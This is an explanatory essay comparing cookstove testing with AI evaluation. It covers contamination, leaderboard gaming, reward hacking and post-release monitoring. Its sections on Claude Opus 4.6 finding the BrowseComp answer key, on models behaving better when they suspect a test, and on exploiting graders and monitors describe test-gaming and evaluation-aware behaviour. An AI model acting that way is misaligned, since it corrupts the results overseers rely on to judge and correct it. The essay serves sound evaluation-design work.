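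An AI company can fix a fault for all its users at once, whereas somebody has to repair each broken stove separately. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT now uses voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials. Anthropic changed Claude's standard instructions to improve its answers to requests for voting advice. But a better model doesn't necessarily help its users more. He and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI users gained more than non-users after any of three major model releases, though few non-users remained by then and the estimates are imprecise.

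Updates also make test results go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies make many changes without announcing them, so even a named model may change during or after a test. OpenAI announced its new source of voting information on 20 October, the same month researchers were collecting answers for the test in NPR's story. By election day, some of the errors they counted may have disappeared and others may have appeared.

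## Can a benchmark score be gamed in ways a stove test cannot?

Yes, an AI model can memorise test answers, look for the answer key during a test and behave differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test. A stove can do none of these, although its maker can tune the design to the test or publish only the best results. How much gaming raises AI scores is less clear. In one well-documented case, correcting for it lowered a model's score by about a quarter of a percentage point. By comparison, METR found a gap of about 24 points between the rate at which AI solutions passed a coding benchmark and the rate at which they satisfied a maintainer.

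### Answers the model has already seen

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because the benchmark's hidden tests rejected correct work and because of contamination. Many developers train their models on code from the public projects that supplied the benchmark's problems, so a model's training data may include the human fixes.

To find out how much models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the human fix and had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model should not have known. An AI judge rated how much each reply revealed. In the worst cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

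All three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. Gemini, given only the reference number of a Django problem about usernames that end in an invisible line break, reproduced details of the task, the corrected code and the line numbers where it belonged.

A model that can recall a fix when prompted may not have relied on it during the test. The evidence that GPT-5.2 relied on recall is better. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including one whose hidden tests required a setting, "edit_only", that the instructions did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1.

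Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark. Over the previous six months, the best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 problems, so contamination could be large enough to account for the whole gain. But 6.2 points is not an estimate of the total inflation, because the 30 problems gained may not be among the 31, and memory may also have helped with easier problems.

Newer questions reduce the problem. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

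Stove testing has no equivalent. Everyone knows in advance that the laboratory will heat water, but this does no harm because the stove still has to heat it. A technician may get better at running a particular stove with practice, but the stove itself doesn't improve with repeated testing.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can also raise a score by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, an influential website that ranks models. Visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

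The researchers examined records of two million contests. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in one month, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had tested none. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided against.

The researchers entered models of their own to see how much this could help. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

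The difference between the identical copies was pure chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. If a company entered 10 identical copies, the best score would be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 copies, it would be about 20 points too high.

Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the best can bring larger gains. Singh and colleagues simulated this but give inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Part of any gain is real, because the company ends up with a version that voters prefer, but the comparison is still unfair to a rival that could enter only one version.

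Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely. They disclose this in the paper. Bias can't easily explain the result for identical copies, since the site's ordinary visitors cast the votes.

A stove maker could do something similar by paying for several series of laboratory tests and publishing the best. ISO's rule of grading on the unfavourable end of the confidence interval gives only a little protection against this. In ISO's example, the rule lowers a stove's graded efficiency by 1.8 points, from 33.7% to 31.9%. With that much variation between series, the best of 10 could be about 1.5 points too high, which would cancel most of the deduction. But each series takes a laboratory days of work, while Chatbot Arena's visitors judge AI models for free.

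### Training to satisfy the grader

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has a weakness, this stage can teach the model to exploit it.

Suppose an AI model is being trained to write a program that puts any list of names in alphabetical order, and the grader tries the program on three lists. A program that stores the three correct results would get full marks but be useless for any other list. Training would reward the model for writing it unless someone noticed. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes it among the behaviours the company investigates before release.

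Reward hacking may explain why some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's software fixes passed the hidden tests without solving the problem, but METR didn't examine how Anthropic trained the model.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of the same model on different mixtures of data and compared them on ArenaHard, a set of requests like those on Chatbot Arena. The version trained without Chatbot Arena data won 23.5% of its contests, while the version whose mixture was 70% Chatbot Arena data won 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks.

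The improvement is useful to people whose requests resemble those of the site's visitors, but the higher score would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of general ability. Access to the data was also uneven. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%.

### What a stove maker can do

Stove makers know what the test will measure, and its rules leave them some room to influence the result:

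- A maker can declare a modest maximum for high power, which also lowers the medium level, as long as the stove can still bring the water almost to the boil.
- The maker's instructions may call for short, dry sticks that few cooks would bother to cut.
- A maker can give the stove a fuel chamber big enough to last the whole test, which avoids the smoke that reloading causes in homes.

A skilled operator can improve the result further by tending the fire carefully.

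It is hard to find a documented case of a maker using these choices to get a better grade while making the stove worse for ordinary cooking. Each choice can also have an innocent explanation. For example, short sticks burn more cleanly, and a large fuel chamber saves the cook from reloading. The carbon projects that overstated their savings mostly did so through surveys and default values, not through stove design.

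Even a stove tuned to the test has to burn its fuel cleanly while the instruments are running, so a buyer who uses the laboratory's fuel and pot and tends the fire the same way should get a similar result. But a model can pass a benchmark problem by recalling the fix, which doesn't show that it can work one out. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to whether it can solve a new problem, even one of exactly the same kind.

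### The model that found the answer key

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. A model needs internet access to attempt it, and the internet also contains material about the benchmark, including leaked answers, which are another form of contamination.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, working as a team of agents, had used such material to answer 11 of the questions. In two cases, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and then found the answer key. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Anthropic believes these are the first documented cases of their kind.

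The model began by searching for the answer legitimately. After hundreds of failed searches, it noted that the question was oddly specific and suspected it came from an exam. It also considered whether the question was unanswerable and meant only to test whether an AI would admit defeat. In one of the two cases, it checked the answer from the key with an ordinary web search, and in the other it submitted the answer without that check.

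The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed for technical reasons. Sometimes the attempt made its performance worse. In four cases it never gave a usable answer because it was searching for the benchmark.

Anthropic doesn't regard this as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to avoid such material. But the company is concerned about how far a model might go to finish a difficult task.

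It corrected the published scores for Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, after improving its checks for cheating. It marked suspect answers from single agents wrong, and for teams it blocked the leaked material and reran the questions.

| Model and set-up | Suspect answers | Still correct when rerun | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Not rerun | 83.97% | 83.73% |
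| Opus 4.6, team | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Not rerun | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, team | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

The Opus 4.6 team could answer most of the suspect questions without the leaks, and none of the corrections reached a full percentage point. But the total depends on how well Anthropic detects cheating, and its original checks missed some of these cases. In the two best-documented cases, the model turned to the answer key only after ordinary research failed. If that is typical, cheating will be most common on the hardest questions, which distinguish the best models from each other.

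A fault in a stove test can also make a stove look cleaner than it is. For example, if smoke escapes from the hood, the filter will catch too little of it. But a stove can't search for such a fault, even when damp wood makes the test harder to pass.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

The BrowseComp case involved evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. An earlier study by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, found that several models were good at telling tests from real tasks. The Decoder reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 at this on tasks where it worked as an agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o close behind.

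On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real task, a model that scores 0.95 will usually rate the test as more likely to be a test. But when tests are rare, most of the tasks it flags as tests may be real. Suppose only one task in 1,000 is a test, and a model flags 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks. It will flag about 110 real tasks for every test it flags.

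A model that recognises a test won't necessarily get a different result. On a benchmark of ability, such as a set of coding problems, recognising the test matters mainly if the model uses that knowledge to find a shortcut or deliberately does badly. It matters much more when researchers want to know how a model would choose to behave, for example whether it would deceive someone to reach a goal. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result doesn't show how it will behave with real users.

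Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the system card, in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, the model's output included a remark that it might be in a test, and the model generally behaved unusually well after such remarks. Apollo Research found that the model deceived people much less often than earlier models had, but could not rule out that the low rates were partly due to the model's awareness of the tests.

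To find out whether recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers located patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with this recognition, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. Bad behaviour became more common in some tests, though generally no more common than in earlier models. This suggests that suspecting a test improved the model's behaviour, but that most of its advantage over earlier models was real. The method isn't exact, since suppressing a pattern may also affect other things the model does.

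A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, so counting how often it mentions a test is not enough. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also tried to estimate this unspoken awareness. It repeated the suppression experiments too, adding a benchmark of biology knowledge. Overall, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as the previous model.

The difficulty will probably grow. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects models to become still more aware of both testing and training, and the main current methods of checking their behaviour to become less reliable.

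Sensors on the stoves in Uganda showed how families cooked after the researchers left. Removing the researchers is not enough to show how an AI model behaves outside a test, because the task itself can contain signs that it is a test.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Some products behaved differently in tests before AI models did. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

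A stove could in principle do the same. Forced-draft stoves already have a fan, and a maker could add a chip that recognised the three 30-minute stages of the ISO test and ran the fan harder during them. It would be an odd feature in a cheap stove, and there is no known case of it, because no maker has had enough to gain.

Volkswagen's engineers had to decide which signs of a test the car should look for and how it should respond. They wrote this into code that investigators could examine and the company could remove. Nobody at Anthropic had to program Claude to recognise BrowseComp. The model had probably learned what benchmarks look like from its training text, and it used that knowledge when its searches failed. A developer who never intended to deceive anyone can therefore end up with a model that recognises tests, and there is no single line of code to delete.

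This also limits what an honest AI developer can promise. A car company can truthfully say that it installed no software to detect tests, but an AI model may recognise tests even if its developer did not train it to.

### A proposed limit on AI that companies could game

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, based partly on a measure called perplexity. Companies would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

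Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Pretraining loss, another common measure, is the logarithm of perplexity.

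Unlike a benchmark, the measure has no answer key to find and no grader to persuade, and it has continued to track progress while many benchmarks became too easy. But until now companies have mostly used it privately, for research, and have had no reason to distort it. Singh and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but warned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

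Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies could game the perplexity measure. A company normally wants its model to look capable, but under a perplexity limit it would gain by making a capable model look weak. In their extreme example, a company trains a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. If the test passage contained a Z, the model would give it zero probability, making its perplexity infinite, which is the worst possible score. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but the company could try a subtler one, such as training on data that worsens the model's predictions in a way that is hard to reverse.

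Companies can also get different figures without cheating, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could handle such differences fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text. The body would also have to adjust for token length, for example by measuring perplexity per character.

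Pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to exploit its grader.

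Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue despite the limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would apply to them, especially if the limit led them to put more effort into the later stages of training.

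Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and think companies could improve the rules over time. To catch abuses, the auditors would need to examine each company's training methods and data, and perhaps retrain its models to reveal hidden abilities. Altman and Brockman's post does not say who would check that companies obey the limit, what would happen to a company that broke it, or where the first limit should be set.

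## Which repairs to stove testing would also work for AI evaluation?

Stove researchers have tried to narrow the gap between laboratory and home results by running stoves at more power levels, having local cooks make local meals in a test kitchen, and measuring fuel, smoke and use in people's homes. AI evaluators could copy all of these. A wider range of conditions and more realistic tasks would help where the only problem is that a benchmark is unlike ordinary use, but developers can still train a model on such tests, and the model may still recognise them as tests. Measuring real use is harder to game, but it is slow and intrusive, and it happens only after people are using the model, which is too late if the model is dangerous.

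### Testing across the stove's range

The water boiling test mostly measures a stove at high power and at a simmer. *The Firepower Sweep Test* (Bilsback, Eilenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduces an alternative that also includes medium power, start-up and shutdown, and measures each phase separately. The researchers tried it on 23 combinations of stove and fuel, and compared the results with water boiling tests and with cooking in homes. The new test reproduced the range of PM2.5 and CO emissions found in homes, including very smoky episodes that the water boiling test usually misses.

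Matching the range of results in homes is easier than matching their average. Johnson and colleagues compared the tests by how completely the fuel burned. For traditional wood stoves, charcoal stoves and rocket stoves (simple wood stoves with an insulated combustion chamber), the sweep test's average fell between the averages from the water boiling test and from homes, so it closed only part of the gap. In a forced-draft stove, fuel burned less completely during the sweep test than in either the boiling test or homes, probably because the stove performed badly while starting up and shutting down.

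The weight given to each phase can produce this kind of error. Suppose a stove emits 30 milligrams of particles a minute during start-up and 5 in each of the other four phases. If the laboratory gives all five phases equal weight, the average is 10 milligrams a minute. In a home where start-up takes 5 minutes of an hour's cooking, the average is about 7.

Records from homes can supply better weights. Bilsback's dissertation, *Residential cookstove emissions* (2018), describes a fairly cheap way to estimate firepower from the temperature at the outlet of the combustion chamber. She combined readings from homes with sweep-test data to predict improved stoves' emissions in use. The predictions were accurate enough to show a stove's probable ISO tier, but they can't be exact for every meal because firepower was only modestly related to emissions and the relationship differed between stoves.

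ISO's 2018 test is largely a simplified version of this approach, with low, medium and high power. Researchers ran the ISO test and the water boiling test on six combinations of stove and fuel in the same US Environmental Protection Agency laboratory: bottled gas, pellets, charcoal, a three-stone fire, a rocket stove and a wood stove with a fan. Most combinations ranked the same on both tests, and their tiers were fairly similar. The comparison included no homes, so it can't show which test is closer to real cooking.

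Parsons and colleagues compared their laboratory results for the Mimi Moto pellet stove with results from homes. The stove emitted an average of 0.5 milligrams of PM2.5 a minute in a water boiling test, 2.6 in a modified ISO test and 8.7 in Rwandan homes. The boiling test probably gave the lowest figure because its long simmer added many minutes with little smoke. The team ran the two laboratory tests in different years and lit the stove slightly differently, so the protocol may not explain the whole difference between the two laboratory figures.

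Even when the researchers copied users' mistakes, laboratory emissions stayed below the highest values from homes. They suspect that the worst cases came from faulty stoves, such as those with a dead battery. Testing the laboratory's working stove at more power levels would not reveal this problem.

Adding conditions also gives laboratories more ways to differ. In Parsons's ISO tests, CO emissions were 89% lower than another laboratory had measured for the same model, probably in part because the two laboratories used fuel chambers of different sizes. Parsons and colleagues also report that an earlier study found kerosene to be the dirtiest way to light the stove, while they found it cleaner than kindling. They used twice as much kerosene as that study, which may explain the difference. They recommend tighter rules so that researchers can compare one factor at a time.

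For AI, the operating range includes vague requests, requests with mistakes, and tools that fail. An evaluator could test the same task under each condition, report the results separately, and then weight them by how often each condition occurs.

| Kind of request | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds | Share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Missing a detail | 70% | 80% | 40% |
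| Contains a mistake | 40% | 60% | 10% |

Model A would score five points higher than Model B on a benchmark with only clear requests. But when the results are weighted by real use, Model A succeeds 79.5% of the time and Model B 83%, so the company should choose Model B.

The varied requests have to resemble the ones people actually make. The simulated patients in the British medical trial were a poor guide to real patients, and "vague requests" that an evaluator invents could also be a poor guide to real requests.

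### Testing with real tasks

A griddle stove can heat several pots at once and keep food warm after the fire has died down, but a test with one pot of water measures neither ability. Masera, Ruiz-Mercado and colleagues (2017), in *Closing the gap between lab and field cookstove tests*, based a test on how people cook in the Purepecha region of Michoacán, Mexico. Two local cooks worked in a simulated kitchen, using either a Patsari (a griddle stove with a chimney) or a traditional U-shaped open fire.

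When the cooks made one dish at a time, the Patsari's savings in fuel and pollution ranged from almost nothing to 63%, depending on the dish and the measure. When the cooks combined the dishes as they would at home, the stove used 35% less wood than the open fire and emitted 65% less PM2.5 and CO. Combining the dishes saved 30 to 44% compared with cooking them one after another on the same stove.

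The fuel saving was similar to what other researchers had measured in homes in the region. Johnson and colleagues add that the open fire and the Patsari also burned their fuel about as completely in this test as in homes. With only two cooks and one region, the match may not hold elsewhere, but it is good evidence that a laboratory test can come close to household results if it copies the whole job. The stove also performed better in this more realistic test than in several of the single-dish tests, so an unrealistic test can understate a product's strengths.

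The Clean Cooking Alliance's *Controlled Cooking Test* (2025) sets out how to build a test of this kind for a single meal:

1. At least three experienced local cooks choose a common meal and agree on the quantities.
2. The testers write down each step and a visible sign that the food is done, such as beans that have split.
3. The cooks practise on every stove.
4. Three cooks each make the meal at least three times on each stove, in a varied order.

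The main result is the fuel energy used per kilogram of cooked food. If a meal weighs 8 kilograms and takes 2.5 kilograms of wood at 15 megajoules per kilogram, the result is 37.5 ÷ 8, or 4.7 megajoules per kilogram. This measures fuel use but not smoke, and it can't be compared directly with a laboratory efficiency grade. Aprovecho's *UCET Protocol* (2025) describes a newer test that measures thermal efficiency during ordinary cooking. The tester has to take the temperature of every ingredient, according to Berger's *Field Testing* (2026).

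Repeating the test makes its result much more precise. If results typically vary by 10% from one run to the next, the 95% margin of error is about 25% after three runs and 8% after nine. This assumes the runs are independent, but three meals by the same cook will probably resemble one another. Likewise, an AI test of 900 requests that all came from three employees mostly shows how well the model serves those three.

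The Alliance's procedure keeps some laboratory conditions. The cooks are trained, the wood is dry and uniform, and the test always takes place in a workshop or laboratory. The procedure makes the task realistic, but the materials and the cooks are still better than average.

*Regional Emission Performance Benchmarks for Cookstove Stacking in the Purepecha Region, Mexico* (Ruiz-García, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) went further by including stacking. A local cook made tortillas, beans, rice and eggs and heated bathwater, dividing the work between stoves as local families do. The test kitchen's volume matched the average for 627 kitchens in the area. The researchers measured the smoke in the air and compared it with predictions from the kind of box model used to set the ISO tiers.

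| Stoves used | PM2.5 measured (micrograms per cubic metre) | PM2.5 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Gas only | 17 | 18 |
| Patsari only | 20 | 40 |
| Patsari, with beans cooked on the open fire | 82 | 1,746 |
| Open fire only | 225 | 4,438 |

Cooking just the beans on the open fire quadrupled the smoke in the kitchen. A test of the Patsari alone would have missed that.

The model was accurate for gas but predicted about 20 times too much smoke for the open fire. It treats smoke as evenly mixed through the room, but hot smoke rises and collects near the ceiling or escapes. The model therefore also overestimates the benefit of replacing the fire. It predicts that switching to the Patsari would remove about 4,400 micrograms per cubic metre, but the measured fall was 205.

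Ruiz-García and colleagues propose regional tiers to correct for this, with a Tier 4 limit of 96 milligrams of PM2.5 a minute instead of ISO's default of 2.7. A change that large needs more support than a few stoves in one test kitchen and similar data from Kenya. Looser limits also make it easier for a stove to get a good grade, but they don't reduce the smoke that reaches the neighbours. Still, the measurements show that even a sound emissions test can mislead if the calculation that turns emissions into health benefits is wrong. A company that converts an AI score into hours saved should likewise check how it does the conversion.

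AI evaluators have built tests from real work. The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that freelancers had completed, and Epoch AI gave models its own employees' tasks. A hospital or a law firm could build a test from its own requests. Staff should decide what counts as finished work before they see the AI's answers, just as cooks agree on when beans are done. The test should also cover the whole job, including the follow-up questions people ask and the other sources they check, because a model may do well on each part but badly on the whole, or the reverse.

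### Measuring stoves in use

ISO's field-testing standard, ISO 19869, covers how often people use the stove, whether they find it easy to use, how much fuel it burns, how much it pollutes, and how safe and durable it is. Researchers can also measure the smoke in the kitchen and how much of it people breathe. The Clean Cooking Alliance notes that the field standard, unlike the laboratory standard, has no tiers. Researchers compare the new stove with whatever the household used before, so the result is an improvement over that particular alternative, and manufacturers can't use it as a general rating on their packaging.

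The contents list of ISO's standard divides the work into stages, which would also suit AI.

| Stage | Stoves | An AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Laboratory tests, use and ease of use | Benchmarks, then a small trial to see whether staff use the tool and can work it |
| Performance assessment | How the stove performs in ordinary cooking | Experts review a sample of the work people produced with the tool |
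| Outcomes assessment | Experiments or observational studies of what changes for households | A comparison of customers or patients served with and without the tool |

Failure at each stage calls for a different response. If the benchmark result is poor, the company needs a better model. If staff get bad answers from a model that did well on the benchmark, they may need training or a simpler way to ask. If the answers are good but customers are no better off, the company may have automated a step that was not causing delays.

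To measure fuel use at home, researchers usually run a kitchen performance test. The family puts all the wood it expects to use in one pile, and a technician weighs the pile each day. The result is daily fuel use per "standard adult", a unit that adjusts for how much different people eat. In Berger's example, a man counts as 1, a woman and a teenage girl as 0.8 each and a two-year-old as 0.5, for a total of 3.1 standard adults. If the family burns 6.2 kilograms of wood a day, it uses 2 kilograms per standard adult.

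Berger suggests measuring at least 100 homes, usually for three days each. Testing before and after the new stove arrives therefore takes about 600 days of household measurements, compared with 18 cooking sessions for a controlled test of the old and new stoves. The two rounds should fall at similar times of year because fuel use changes with the seasons. Homes near the main road are easier to sample but may not be typical. According to *Sensor data to measure Hawthorne effects in cookstove evaluation*, the standard advice is to avoid weekends and holidays to reduce variation, but that leaves out the days when families may cook most.

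Sensors reduce some of this work. One kind weighs the woodpile continuously, and another records the stove's temperature. Berger recommends leaving the temperature sensor on the stove for 30 days to see how people normally cook, then checking whether they change their habits during the test. She expects the kitchen performance test to disturb people less than a test where someone watches them cook, though in Uganda the daily visits alone changed which stove people used.

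### Reviewing and monitoring AI after release

METR's study of software maintainers, which included human fixes for comparison, is a good example for expert review to follow. A company could have experts judge a random sample of its own output in the same way, without telling them which pieces AI wrote. A sample of 200 pieces gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one METR found.

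An AI developer can also test a new model on past conversations before releasing it. The developer removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and checks the result. Because the requests come from real people, they are realistically vague and untidy, and they occur in their natural proportions. The main weakness is that the people were responding to the old model. If the new model had asked a useful question earlier, the conversation might have gone differently, and a replay can't show what the person would have said.

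Finding rare failures takes large samples. If a model does something harmful in one reply in 10,000, the developer has to check about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic estimated that requests for voting advice make up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. For problems this rare, it makes more sense to search for the relevant conversations and test them separately, then use their share of all conversations to estimate how many people the problem affects.

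Before release, the developer should write down the failure rate it predicts from the replays, then compare it with the rate in real use. Suppose it predicts that 2% of replies will contain a serious error and later finds 3%. The prediction was a third too low, and the developer can allow for that next time. If the prediction is off by 1% one time and 10% the next, the test isn't much use for prediction. Bilsback's work on stoves similarly tested whether laboratory data and firepower readings could together predict emissions in homes.

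Privacy is a much bigger problem for AI than for stoves. A temperature sensor shows when a family cooked, while a chatbot's records may contain an illness, a legal dispute or a company's plans. Even without names, the records may reveal who wrote them. Developers therefore have good reason not to publish the conversations, but outsiders then can't check the results, as in the dispute over Claude's voting information. An independent auditor could examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals. A company that uses the model can also review its own staff's conversations if the staff know and agree, though they may then behave differently, as cooks may when a visitor is watching.

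Delay is also a bigger problem for AI than for stoves. A stove study that compares the same season in two years is still useful if the stove remains on sale. AI scores can rise sharply in a year, as they did on the Remote Labor Index, so a year-long AI study might describe a model that few people still use. Replays and continuous monitoring are faster, but a trial that measures effects on patients or customers is harder to speed up.

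### Which repairs survive gaming?

A stove designed to burn cleanly from start-up to shutdown is a better stove, even if its maker only wanted a good grade. The same doesn't always hold for AI models. If an evaluator publishes every vague or mistaken request in a benchmark, a developer can train a model on them, and the model may learn the answers without getting better at handling such requests in general. The evaluator can instead publish the method and a few examples, keep the scored questions secret, and replace them regularly.

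Tests built from real tasks have the same weakness once they are public. The freelance projects and software bugs that make a benchmark realistic may already be on the internet with their solutions. Recent conversations are safer because they took place after the developer collected the training data. A developer that also trains on users' conversations loses this protection unless it sets the test conversations aside first.

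A realistic test is harder to recognise, but the model may still recognise it. A replayed chat may look exactly like a live one. Replaying a longer task, in which the model reads files and runs programs, requires imitation files and programs, and a missing folder or wrong date could reveal the test. Developers can check by mixing replays with live conversations and measuring how well the model tells them apart. If it does no better than guessing, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the model might be able to tell them apart without showing it.

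Monitoring real use largely avoids the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested, since the behaviour being measured is the behaviour that matters. But people can still manipulate the reported results, as C-Quest's staff did with surveys of real homes. An AI company could leave out a difficult group of customers or count abandoned conversations as successes, so the company being judged should not choose the sample. Satisfaction ratings are no substitute for monitoring use, as the Orissa trial showed. If the developer trains the model to score well on the monitor, the model can learn to exploit the monitor's weaknesses, so the developer needs a second check that is not used in training.

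None of this helps with an ability that would do serious harm the first time someone used it, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Developers still have to test for such abilities before release. Monitoring can then show whether people are trying to misuse the model, but it can't replace the test.

### Keeping the cheap tests

Stove designers still use laboratory tests. Berger recommends them early on, when a designer needs to compare many small changes. She recommends field tests at the start, to learn what people need, and at the end, to check the design. Between the laboratory tests and the final field tests, she suggests cooking some real food as a reality check, without repeating it enough for firm statistics. An AI developer could do the same by reading 20 real conversations after each major change, even if the benchmark score had gone up.

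The final check matters because good laboratory results are often not enough. Aprovecho's *Learning From The Field, Part 2* (2022) reports that its team expected a rocket stove to smoke a little in a field test, but found it no real improvement over an open fire. In 2011, the US Department of Energy set goals of 50% less fuel and 90% less PM2.5. Some fan and pellet stoves come close to these goals in the laboratory, but Aprovecho says they frequently miss them in the field.

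Cheap tests are most useful for deciding what to test next. Suppose a company is considering 20 AI models or set-ups. For each one, a benchmark costs $100, a test on the company's own tasks costs $2,000, and a trial with staff costs $20,000. Running the staff trial on all 20 would cost $400,000. If the benchmark narrows the field to five and the test on the company's own tasks narrows it to two, the total is $52,000.

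Screening with a benchmark might eliminate the best candidate, just as a boiling test might eliminate a good griddle stove. The company can check for this by occasionally sending a low scorer to the next stage. METR did something similar when it showed maintainers 31 fixes that had failed the automatic tests. If low scorers keep doing well, the company should change the benchmark.
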